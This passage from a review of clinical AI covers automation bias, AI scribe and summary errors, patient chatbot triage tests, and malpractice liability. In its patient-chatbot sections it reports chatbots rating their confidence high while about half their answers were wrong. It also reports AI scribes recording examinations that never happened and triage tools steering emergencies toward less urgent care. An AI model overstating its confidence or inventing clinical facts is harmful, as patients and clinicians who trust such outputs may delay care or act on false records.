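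One group saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. The rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families. The group with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

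The result is promising, because this team's earlier trial found that training alone left doctors vulnerable to planted errors. But the doctors received both cues together, so it is unclear which one helped. Planted errors may also be unusually easy for other models to detect, since ChatGPT did not make them. Models that learned from similar text may share many of their real errors, in which case the light would be green beside a wrong answer.

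Suppose a tool is wrong in 10 of 100 cases, and doctors without a light catch 5 of the errors and miss 5. If the light is red for 6 of the 10 errors, doctors might catch 5 of those 6 but only 1 of the 4 with a green light, so they would miss 4. If it is red for only 3 errors, they might catch all 3 but only 1 of the other 7, so they would miss 6. Before buying the system, a hospital should therefore ask how often the light is green when the tool itself is wrong. The hospital would also have to pay to run three more models on every case.

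### Tools that withhold doubtful answers

Some developers hide a prediction when it is likely to be wrong. Simulations of this approach usually assume that clinicians will then decide as they would have without the tool. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, who ran the 2023 respiratory failure experiment, tested that assumption on 259 clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025). Each patient in the test cases might have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination, and each condition needed its own treatment. When the software withheld a prediction, clinicians saw a message that the model "defers to you".

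| On the predictions that the software got wrong or would withhold | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Prediction withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong predictions recovered some of the lost accuracy and brought unneeded treatment back to its usual level. But clinicians still missed as many needed treatments as when they saw those predictions. They missed about 11 more of every 100 needed treatments than they did without the tool. In respiratory failure, missing a needed treatment may be more dangerous than giving an unnecessary one.

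Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a missing prediction to mean that the patient did not have the condition, or paid more attention to the conditions that still had one. The nurses on the imaginary ward made a similar mistake about their silent alarm. All the clinicians had confirmed beforehand that a withheld prediction did not indicate anything about the patient, and they had to rate all three conditions, so neither a warning nor a form with a box for each condition was enough to prevent the problem. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in practice and by 2 among those who had. Experience may help, but the two groups also differed in age and profession.

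A real tool would probably do worse, because the researchers used the correct diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide. A real tool has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong, and would sometimes show a wrong one. Hiding all the predictions for a patient when any of them is doubtful might work better. In an earlier wildlife conservation experiment, where people saw either all of the AI's output or none of it, withholding the output reduced the harm from AI errors. Hospitals would still need to test this approach with clinicians, and it would also hide some correct predictions.

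### Shifting responsibility

In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (2026), Liu and Wu tested whether doctors check more carefully if they know they will answer for the result. The study had 96 physicians in four groups of 24. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, then saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasoning for each case and could change their answer if the two differed.

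| What the physicians were told about responsibility | Correct final diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.2% |
| The physician is fully responsible | 59.6% |
| The physician and the AI's developers share it equally | 49.6% |
| Responsibility depends on the situation, with a reminder when physician and AI disagree | 71.7% |

Full responsibility made no measurable difference, so a policy that "the clinician remains responsible" may do little to improve checking. Equal responsibility may have made physicians less careful, but that result could be due to chance. The reminders were only a few words on a screen, yet they raised accuracy by 12.5 points. An effect that large may well shrink in a larger trial.

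The trial also doesn't show how the reminders worked. Physicians who received them changed their diagnoses more often than those told nothing, so they may have improved by accepting more good advice rather than catching bad advice. Reminders add little burden at first, but Liu and Wu warn that doctors could stop noticing them, as they do with other frequent alerts. When a physician and the AI agreed, the software moved straight to the next case, so the reminders could not catch shared mistakes, which the Spanish study described earlier suggests are common.

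### AI-written notes and summaries

A diagnosis is a single answer that a doctor can compare with their own. A note or summary is harder to check because it may contain dozens of statements, any of which could be wrong. It may also leave out something important, which a reader can notice only if they know the missing fact from somewhere else.

#### What scribes get wrong

Fox's team ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and examined the resulting 565 notes. They used AI models to search for errors and counted only those that survived review by models told to reject any they reasonably could. About 31% of notes contained at least one such error. A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 sampled errors, and a clinician outside the study upheld all 12 in a separate sample.

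Access to patient records, which the scribes lacked, might have prevented some errors. Leaving out invented identities and dates reduces the figure to 25%. The strictness of the review matters far more. On one sample of notes, the share with an error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard. A seller's error rate therefore means little unless the seller explains how it counted errors. The study had no doctor-written notes for comparison, so it cannot show whether scribes make more errors than doctors.

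Fox and colleagues' most practical finding is where the errors were. One note halved a prescribed dose of paracetamol. Another recorded an aspirin allergy for a patient with chest pain whose answer about allergies was inaudible, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Two of the products recorded physical examinations that could not have happened because the consultations were by telephone, and some notes recorded planned tests as already done. They advise clinicians to look closely at allergies and medicines, examination findings, the patient's identity, the diagnosis they gave the patient, and anything the note records as done. This is a sensible use of limited time, although it will miss errors elsewhere in the note.

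#### What doctors miss

Fox's study did not test whether doctors would have caught these errors before signing. In 2025 Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors (PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). Between 13 and 15 of the doctors did not address the errors adequately, according to epocrates, and they sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. A catch rate of roughly 25–35% is poor, although the study was small and no real patients were waiting for the replies.

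Doctors catch some kinds of error much more often than others. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial at a children's emergency department in which an AI model drafted 58 of the 117 discharge documents analyzed. Doctors removed 18 of 22 unsupported additions but corrected only 6 of 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly. "MS", for example, can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, and either looks plausible in a finished sentence. Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts, so a hospital cannot assume that an edited draft is free of errors.

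Reviewers found no seriously consequential discrepancies in the final records. That is reassuring, but 58 documents are too few to rule out a serious error in one of every 20 AI-drafted documents. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is 3/58, or about 5%.

A summary of a long hospital stay is harder to check because few readers know everything in the record. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a study by Bodanki and colleagues of a summary tool built into Epic's records software at seven hospitals. An automated detector flagged 11.8% of the 40,452 facts in 671 summaries as invented. The average summary contained about 60 facts, about seven of them flagged. A doctor who spent 90 seconds on such a summary would have about 1.5 seconds to check each fact against the record.

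The 11.8% is a rough estimate because the researchers validated the detector on only five summaries, where it agreed with physicians on 97% of facts. The tool also drew on only 5.8% of a patient's notes on average. Many hospital notes repeat one another, so it did not necessarily miss 94% of the important facts, but a reader cannot tell from the summary what the other notes contained. Even so, 46% of surveyed clinicians felt comfortable relying on the tool with little verification.

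Other evidence is more favorable. *For the record* cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, perhaps because many of those errors look odd on the page. In another study, physicians gave feedback on 100 AI-written hospital summaries in live use. TechTarget reports that they found omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and invented details in 2%, and judged 88% of the unedited summaries to have no potential for harm. These figures suggest that most errors in such summaries are minor, but they include only the errors the physicians noticed. epocrates (2026) also reports the study's warning that pressure to see more patients could cancel the benefit.

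Checking can remove useful material. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues had six emergency doctors edit AI drafts of discharge notes. The edited notes were better than notes the doctors wrote themselves, but according to JUCM, they scored slightly lower for completeness than the unedited drafts, at 4.23 against 4.34 out of 5.

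#### Can software find the omissions?

A hospital might use a second AI model to compare each note with the transcript. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested this by removing a known fact from some notes and adding or altering one in others. They measured how often a model scored the faulty note below the original, where guessing would give 50%. Across eight designs, the model did so 79–94% of the time when a fact was added or altered, but only 50–63% of the time when one was missing.

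The models did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method caught 25% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 3% of complete notes. Another caught 37% and wrongly flagged 6%. These checkers could add to a human check but would still miss most notes with omissions. People may not share the models' weakness with omissions, since Fox's team cites a planted-error study in which physicians caught them about as often as factual errors.

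Software can also give the clinician a list of possible omissions to check. *OmitEHR* (2026) tested this on 25 AI-written hospital summaries, with ten suggestions for each. On average, at least one of two clinicians confirmed 5.6 of the ten, but both confirmed only 2.8. The clinician would therefore have to reject about four suggestions per summary, and even experts would often disagree about what the summary should include.

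A hospital testing software that flags likely omissions should judge the final document rather than count the omissions a reader notices, because noticing more of them does not guarantee a better document. In a small study reported in *CARE* (2026), all three clinicians identified more omissions with the flags, but editing reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points with or without them.

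### When a check is not enough

A hospital can calculate how good a check has to be before it hands a riskier job to a tool:

catch rate needed = 1 − (harmful errors the hospital will accept ÷ harmful errors the tool makes)

Suppose doctors' own discharge summaries contain 6 harmful errors per 100, and AI drafts contain 10. For patients to be no worse off, the check must catch at least 40% of the errors in the drafts. If doctors catch 30%, in line with Biro's experiment, 7 errors per 100 summaries will still reach patients. That is more than the 6 in summaries doctors write themselves, so the check doesn't catch enough to justify having the tool write the drafts.

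The hospital can measure the share of errors its staff catch by planting known errors in practice drafts. If staff catch 15 of 50, the true rate is probably between 19% and 44%, so the hospital could not safely assume a rate of 40%. The hospital can also compare the tool's original drafts with the signed versions, as the discharge trial did, to learn which kinds of error staff miss. Some checks can be known to fail without a test, because the reader has no independent information or the harm occurs before anyone reads the output.

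A second reader is worth adding when the first lacks skill or information that the second has. In a pilot at NYU Langone Health covering 100 admissions, trainee doctors edited AI-written summaries less than physician-written ones, and senior doctors then found more inaccuracies in the AI-written summaries (Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*). In the example above, a second reader who caught 30% of the remaining 7 errors would reduce them to about 5, fewer than in the doctors' own summaries. But if each reader relied on the other and caught only 15%, about 7 errors would remain, and the hospital would have paid for a second reader without reducing errors.

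When nobody has the time or information to check a tool's work properly, the tool should have a narrower job. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* describes a scribe that recorded only which medicines a patient took, using video as well as sound. In simulated interviews with pharmacists, it made 46 errors in 2,160 pieces of information, and only 10 of those errors were omissions. Many of the others were incorrect details, such as a 160 mg tablet recorded as 145 mg, which a pharmacist can check against the box on the table.

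## Deciding what patients can safely ask of a chatbot

When a patient asks a chatbot for advice, no clinician reviews the answer, so the patient has to check it alone. Patients usually have three of the four things a check needs: time, the freedom to disagree, and knowledge about their own bodies that the chatbot lacks. But few have the fourth, the ability to recognize a medical mistake, and careful reading doesn't make up for that.

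The patient also chooses what to mention. A doctor would ask someone with a severe headache how quickly it began, because a sudden start can mean bleeding around the brain. A patient who doesn't know this may not mention that the headache started suddenly, and the chatbot may then give an answer that doesn't fit their condition.

### Five jobs that patients give chatbots

More than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). Among other things, they ask it to explain laboratory results, help them prepare for appointments and suggest what to do next. These tasks differ in how much harm a wrong answer can do and how likely someone is to notice the error.

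| Job | What a wrong answer could do | Who might catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining a test result | Alarm the patient or falsely reassure them | The clinician who ordered the test |
| Preparing for a visit | Waste part of the visit | The clinician at the visit |
| Judging urgency | Delay emergency care | Nobody, if the patient stays at home |
| Replacing a visit | Leave an illness undiagnosed or badly treated | Nobody, until the patient gets worse |
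| Support in a mental health crisis | Leave a person in danger without human help | Nobody, if the person is alone |

### Explaining a result and preparing for a visit

In *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, the family physician Lin counts both of these as low-stakes uses. There is little direct evidence on how well chatbots explain results to patients. The closest is a test of urgency advice by Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. Half of its cases included findings such as laboratory results or vital signs. ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health product, gave the right advice in 77.9% of those cases and in 54.6% of the cases that described only symptoms and history.

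A chatbot can explain a condition correctly and still give dangerous advice. In one case, a man with type 1 diabetes had results showing diabetic ketoacidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that needs emergency treatment. ChatGPT Health recognized the condition as early or mild, but in 5 of 16 responses it advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. A patient can fairly safely ask what "bicarbonate" means, but if they use the answer to decide whether to wait, they are also relying on the chatbot to judge urgency.

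*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, by Google researchers Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), analyzed 802 US adults who used one of two kinds of chatbot built on the same language model. One kind guided them through set steps, such as describing their health, learning what to expect and listing questions. The other had only minimal instructions. Among those who answered a survey afterwards, 73.8% of the guided group felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of the other group.

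Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so it cannot show that a chatbot prepares people better than a pen and paper would. Patients' feeling of being prepared is a poor measure of how prepared they are. Clinicians who reviewed the conversations also preferred the guided version overall, but their ratings of individual conversations did not correlate significantly with the patients' own. Helping patients prepare is still a sensible job for a chatbot, because they are about to see someone who can correct a wrong idea.

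### Judging urgency: the ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on January 7, 2026, partly to advise people how urgently to see a clinician. Within days, Ramaswamy's team at Mount Sinai in New York tested it on 60 written cases. They presented each case in 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient had trouble getting care, and whether a friend or relative had commented on how serious the problem was. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency each time. Three physicians had already set the correct level, and half the cases had a single right answer:

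| Care the patient needed | Responses | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% |

The paper's abstract describes failures at the two extremes of urgency and gives the figures 35% and 48%. These are the shares of correct answers, though they are easy to misread as failure rates. ChatGPT Health gave overly urgent advice in 64.8% of the non-urgent cases, mostly by suggesting a scheduled visit, and never sent these patients to an emergency department. In 51.6% of the emergencies, it advised less urgent care than the patient needed.

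That second figure has had the most attention, but it comes from only two illnesses. The researchers also tested four textbook emergencies separately, and the results were very different:

| Emergency | Responses that under-triaged it |
|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 28 of 32 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 32 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis or a tear in the aorta | 0 of 128 |

Counting all six illnesses together would give a rate of 17%, so the overall rate depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers chose. It is more useful for a patient to know that ChatGPT Health recognized emergencies with well-known symptoms but often missed one whose danger lay in how it was developing. In the asthma case, it noted an early sign that the patient's breathing was failing but discounted it, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

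Comments from friends or family also changed the advice, but only in cases where two neighboring levels of urgency were both reasonable. The advice shifted in 13.3% of responses with such a comment and 3.3% without one. Only slightly more than half of all the shifts were toward less urgent care, and nearly all the shifts that followed a comment stayed within what the physicians considered acceptable. A patient who adds "my friend thinks it's nothing" could still change the advice in a close case.

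Race and sex had no significant effect, unlike in some tests of language models described earlier, but the study was too small to rule out an effect. Its results are compatible with under-triage being from 8 percentage points less common to 14 points more common in Black than in White patients.

ChatGPT Health ran on a small model, GPT-5 mini, at the time. In response to the study, an OpenAI spokesperson said that only a limited number of people could use the product and that the company was still improving its safety before a wider release, Medical Economics reported.

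#### Did the multiple-choice format cause the failures?

The researchers' prompt required ChatGPT Health to pick one letter from A to D, even if it would normally have asked a question first. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined how much this format affected the results. In their first experiment, which used newly written cases, three of five models recommended emergency care for an asthma attack in 0–24% of trials when they had to choose a letter, but in every trial when they could answer in their own words.

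An earlier version of the paper concluded that the format drove the failures. The current version withdraws the broader claim that natural conversation rescues performance, because a second experiment pointed the other way. In that experiment, six models answered Mount Sinai's own cases in four formats. These were the results for the four written cases behind the 51.6% figure:

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
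|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter with explanation | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter only | 21% |

The 50% figure makes the free-text answers look more alarming than they were. For the two cases that described only symptoms, the answers typically advised same-day care, and a visit to an emergency department if a reading was high or symptoms got worse. The scoring system had no level for this, so the AI judges counted it as "within 24–48 hours". A physician who reviewed two of these answers considered them appropriate and safe, and also doubted that the asthma case was clearly an emergency, although Mount Sinai's three physicians had classed it as one.

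The Mount Sinai study changed one detail at a time, so it is good evidence that a friend's comment can alter the advice. Its four written cases cannot give a reliable rate of missed emergencies. The replication shows that the measured rate depends on the format, but it did not test ChatGPT Health itself and cannot separate changes in the models' advice from changes in how the judges scored it. Neither study let a patient reply, although 60% of the free-text answers in the replication made more urgent care depend on something the patient had to check or watch for. Such an answer may work well for a person with diabetes who uses a ketone meter, but badly for someone who reads only the first line.

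#### Newer models and other tools

Later tests have found fewer missed emergencies, but the rates still vary widely between products. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* used questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk cases, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. In *OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side in a Structured Test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) ran the Mount Sinai cases on a tool designed for physicians. The tool under-triaged 12.5% of the emergencies, and these errors all occurred in cases without test results.

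A high overall score can be misleading. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models chose the right level of care 89% of the time, but half of the 50 cases were emergencies. A program that sent every patient to the emergency department, without assessing any of them, would have scored 50%.

Some evidence from real patients supports tools built to assess symptoms. Cheng (2026), writing for 2 Minute Medicine, describes a study in which one such tool reduced patients' uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of care. A review, *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, found under-triage rates of 2% to 17.2%. No study in the review reported a serious adverse event caused by the tools, which is reassuring, but small studies could easily miss rare harms. These results don't carry over to a general chatbot, which may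 not ask the same questions.

### What happens when people do the asking

In the urgency tests of language models, researchers wrote the patient's message, but *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), an Oxford study, had members of the public write their own. It produced the results mentioned earlier, in which chatbots were 95% accurate alone but did much worse with volunteers.

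The 1,298 UK participants imagined having the symptoms in one or two of ten everyday scenarios. They named the conditions that might be responsible and chose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the NHS site.

| A relevant condition was named by | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
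|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant, afterwards | Under 35% | Under 35% | Under 35% |

Missing information explains part of the first drop. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the participant's opening message left out information the model needed. Only 7 of those 16 participants mentioned further symptoms later.

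The second drop happened after the model had named a relevant condition. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, and only 34% of their suggestions were correct. Participants' final lists were hardly better, at 39% correct, so people were poor at picking out the right suggestion. Similar messages could also get opposite advice. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in much the same way, but one got advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

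The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did. The models alone chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time, but people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group.

This is strong evidence that a chatbot's score when tested alone does not predict how well people will do when they use it. It is weaker evidence about today's chatbots, because the experiment took place in 2024 and the participants were not ill. Newer models may be better at drawing out missing facts. In the replication described above, 37% of the free-text answers included at least one question for the patient. But those tests ended before anyone could reply, so they cannot show whether the exchange between patient and chatbot now works.

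Developers cannot find out what patients can safely ask of a chatbot by having a language model play the patient. When Bean's team tried this, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. They also did poorly on different scenarios than real people did.

### Replacing a visit

The case for using a chatbot in place of a doctor rests mainly on comparisons of written answers. OpenAI asked physicians to answer representative health questions with unlimited time and internet access, but no AI. Other physicians rated these answers below those of GPT-5.5 Instant, the model available to free users since May 2026. The raters also found that the model's answers missed fewer warning signs and more often included requests for missing information.

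These results are more recent than the Oxford study and suggest that current models can write very good replies. But OpenAI ran the comparison itself, and it compared only the replies, not what people did after reading them. OpenAI also reports that the share of health answers flagged for possible factual problems fell by 71% in two months. That could be a fall from 10% to about 3% or from 1% to about 0.3%, which would mean very different things to a patient.

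During a visit, a doctor can also feel a swollen abdomen, notice that the patient is short of breath and order a blood test. The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) reports that doctors are still better at weighing treatment options, which often depend on what a particular patient wants and can tolerate. None of the studies described here tracked whether patients who used a general chatbot instead of a doctor recovered as well.

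### Support in a mental health crisis

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these tests of psychiatric urgency. The researchers gave each chatbot 112 written cases at four levels of urgency. The chatbots rated 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%, 95% interval 1.8% to 15.9%) as less urgent than they were. All their other errors overstated the urgency. Newer models did not consistently recognize more emergencies than older ones from the same company.

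The chatbots also rated their own confidence as high 95.6% of the time, although only about half their answers were correct, and they gave high ratings in all 23 missed emergencies. A chatbot's stated confidence therefore tells a patient almost nothing. Some people still rely on it, such as a participant in the Oxford study who justified a decision by saying that the AI had seemed confident.

A 5.5% miss rate is encouraging, but the test was easier than real use. Another language model wrote the messages, which included every relevant fact and were typically more than 500 words long. A person in crisis might type one line, or talk about something else.

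A chatbot must also respond well to an emergency, not just recognize it. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, ChatGPT gave a complete crisis response in 12 of 30 cases, Gemini in 8 and Doubao in 4. Good results at sorting cases by urgency are weak evidence that a chatbot can support someone through a crisis, just as Tessa's trial was weak evidence that Tessa could help people who were already ill.

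ChatGPT Health was also unreliable at showing a banner with the number of the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, which was supposed to appear when a user was at risk. The Mount Sinai team tested 14 written cases of people with suicidal thoughts, and the banner appeared for only 4. For a man who had thought about an overdose, it appeared in all 16 responses when he described only his symptoms, but never when the message also included normal blood results, which have no bearing on the danger. The banner was also more reliable for a patient who had not thought of a method than for patients who had, although people who have thought of a method are usually in more danger. Someone thinking about suicide should contact a crisis line or go to an emergency department, as the researchers advise in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, and should not wait for a chatbot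 to suggest it.

### When the alternative is no advice

ECRI, a US patient safety nonprofit, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots first among health technology hazards for 2026. ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* explains that millions of people rely on chatbots for health information, although nobody has validated them for that purpose and regulators do not treat them as medical devices. Chatbots also sound like experts when they are wrong. When ECRI consulted one, its answer was that staff could safely place an electrode for electrical surgery over a patient's shoulder blade, which could have caused burns. The ranking reflects expert judgment, informed by incident reports and testing, so it does not mean that chatbots injure more people than any other technology on the list.

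ECRI expects the risk to grow as rising costs and clinic closures lead more patients to use chatbots in place of professional advice. Reduced access to care is also the best argument for chatbots. About 70% of health conversations with ChatGPT take place outside clinic hours, according to OpenAI figures reported by Medical Economics. ECRI advises people to verify a chatbot's answers with a knowledgeable source, but people who ask a chatbot at night may be doing so because they can't reach one.

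The Oxford study is less relevant to these people than it first appears, because its control group could use the internet, including the NHS website. It found that chatbots were no better than good alternatives, but it does not show whether they are better than no help at all. However, many people who can reach a chatbot can also reach a reliable website or a telephone advice line, so comparing chatbots with no help is often the wrong comparison.

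For urgent symptoms, how safely patients can use a chatbot depends a lot on whether they let it persuade them to stay at home. Suppose 100 people have an emergency, and 60 would go to hospital without any advice. The table shows how many would go if they always followed the chatbot's advice, and how many would go if they followed it only when it told them to seek care.

| Emergencies the chatbot recognizes | Go to hospital if all follow its advice | Go to hospital if it can only persuade them to seek care |
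|---|---|---|
| 48% | 48 | 79 |
| 90% | 90 | 96 |

If 60 of 100 people with emergencies would go to hospital without advice, only 48 would go if they all followed a chatbot that recognizes 48% of emergencies. If they used the same chatbot only as a reason to seek care, and never as a reason to stay home, about 79 would go. The actual increase would probably be smaller, because chatbots may miss the same emergencies that patients underestimate. But a wrong answer could not keep anyone at home who would otherwise have gone.

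Patients can therefore reasonably ask a chatbot whether they should worry about a symptom they were planning to ignore, but they should not use it to decide whether to ignore one that already worries them. The Mount Sinai researchers advise people with worsening or concerning symptoms, such as chest pain, shortness of breath, a severe allergic reaction or a change in mental state, to seek care directly instead of relying on a chatbot alone.

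The drawback of this rule is unnecessary visits. In one study of a symptom-assessment tool, 60% of the people who received overly urgent advice intended to follow it. A patient with a sore throat who lives two hours from a clinic or pays for each visit could lose a day's wages on a visit where they are only told to rest.

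## Settling who answers for an error

Liability, or legal responsibility for a harm, usually means paying compensation. It also affects how much clinicians rely on a tool. If software flags a scan that a radiologist thinks is normal, the radiologist can dismiss the flag and risk a lawsuit, or order another scan at almost no personal risk. Radiologists who expect a court to side with the software have a reason to follow it even when they think it is wrong.

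### Where the clinician, hospital and maker stand

In the United States and Germany, a patient who sues for malpractice must generally prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care and injured them by breaching it. The hardest question is often whether a reasonably careful doctor would have done the same. American juries decide this after hearing experts from each side, while German judges rely heavily on independent, court-appointed experts.

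When software only advises, most legal experts consider the clinician liable for the final decision, according to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*. The review also warns that once a tool becomes part of standard care, a doctor could be negligent for ignoring it. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* describes an older analysis of eight scenarios, which concluded that doctors would face liability only if they departed from standard care. But the analysis had almost no court decisions to draw on, and experts say that radiology still has few precedents.

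A hospital generally answers for the negligence of its employees, but many American doctors are contractors, so the hospital may not have to answer for their mistakes. A patient can also argue that the hospital itself chose a tool carelessly or gave staff too little time to check it.

A patient can sue the tool's maker over a defective product or a missing warning. In the United States, 510(k) clearance generally does not block such a lawsuit, but courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. Makers can also argue that the doctor made the final decision, and their contracts with hospitals may limit what they pay. From December 9, 2026, EU countries must apply new product liability rules that explicitly cover software.

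Hospitals often don't settle who answers for an error until something goes wrong. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of AI in hospitals, describes a study in which 12 patients had a missed blood clot in the lung, and it remained unclear who should answer for the misses.

### Elish's argument: the nearest person takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, argues that when an automated system fails, its human operator can take the blame despite having had little control over it. This protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

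One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand. Much of the public discussion centred on the serious mistakes they made. But automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at that altitude, and they had to take over at the most difficult moment.

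The operator who pressed the key to continue on the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, was the last person to act, but her screen showed a false dose. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, doctors accepted that they would answer for errors but pointed out that they do not control how the systems are designed.

Surveys suggest that most people would blame the clinician. In *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, a 2026 survey in Romania, 77.4% of respondents blamed the clinician for an incorrect diagnosis made with AI, 49.5% the developer and 28.3% the institution (they could choose more than one). An American survey, *Public vs physician views of liability for artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), found that 66% of the public and 57% of physicians would hold the physician liable. Physicians were more likely than the public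 to blame the vendor (44% versus 33%).

Elish's argument does not excuse every operator. A radiologist who signs a report without opening the scan had control and did not use it. A fair investigator would ask whether the person had the time, information, skill and freedom to catch the error.

### What mock jurors decide

In late November 2026 Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reported on experiments in which members of the public acted as jurors. The main one appeared in *NEJM AI* in 2025. More than 1,300 people read about two radiologists whose patients were suing them, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed lung cancer. The researchers varied what the jurors learned about AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results for the brain bleed:

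| What the jurors learned about the software | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of any software | 56% |
| It missed the bleed too | 50% |
| It missed the bleed too, and a known share of its all-clear results are wrong | About 33% |
| It flagged the bleed | 73% |

In the lung cancer case, 78.7% of participants sided with the patient when the software had flagged the cancer. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, suspects people think AI "gets everything perfect", which would explain why they became more lenient after learning its error rate.

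Part of the jump to 73% may be fair, because a radiologist who sees a flag has more reason to look again than one with no software. But jurors hear only about the flag that proved correct, not the false flags the same radiologist rightly dismissed.

Suppose a radiologist disagrees with 100 flags for brain bleeds and is right about 98 of them. If she dismisses them all, she misses two bleeds. If both patients sued and the cases went to trial, she could expect to lose one or two. If she orders another scan for all 100, she faces no such lawsuits, but 98 people have a scan they did not need. The extra scans may be worthwhile for brain bleeds, which can kill within hours, but they are less so for findings that are seldom dangerous. Patients bear most of the burden of these scans in anxiety, radiation and bills.

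#### Reading the scan twice

The same group later tested whether the radiologist's procedure matters. In the experiment, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, the group gave 282 mock jurors one of two versions of the brain bleed case. When the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the software flagged it, nearly 75% of jurors found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care. The share was 53% when the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the flag.

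The radiologist missed the bleed in both versions, so the extra reading helped the doctor but not the patient. Still, the result gives doctors a legal reason to record their own opinion before seeing the tool's.

#### Following unusual advice

Legal scholars once expected liability to discourage doctors from following AI, because courts favour standard care and a tool may recommend something else. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, tested this on 2,560 laypeople in two countries and 248 German physicians. Each participant read about a cancer patient harmed by a chemotherapy dose. The software had recommended either the standard dose or a different one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that a reasonably careful doctor could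 have made the same decision.

| Software's advice | Doctor's decision | US laypeople | German laypeople | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepted | 5.5 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Standard dose | Rejected | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Different dose | Accepted | 5.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
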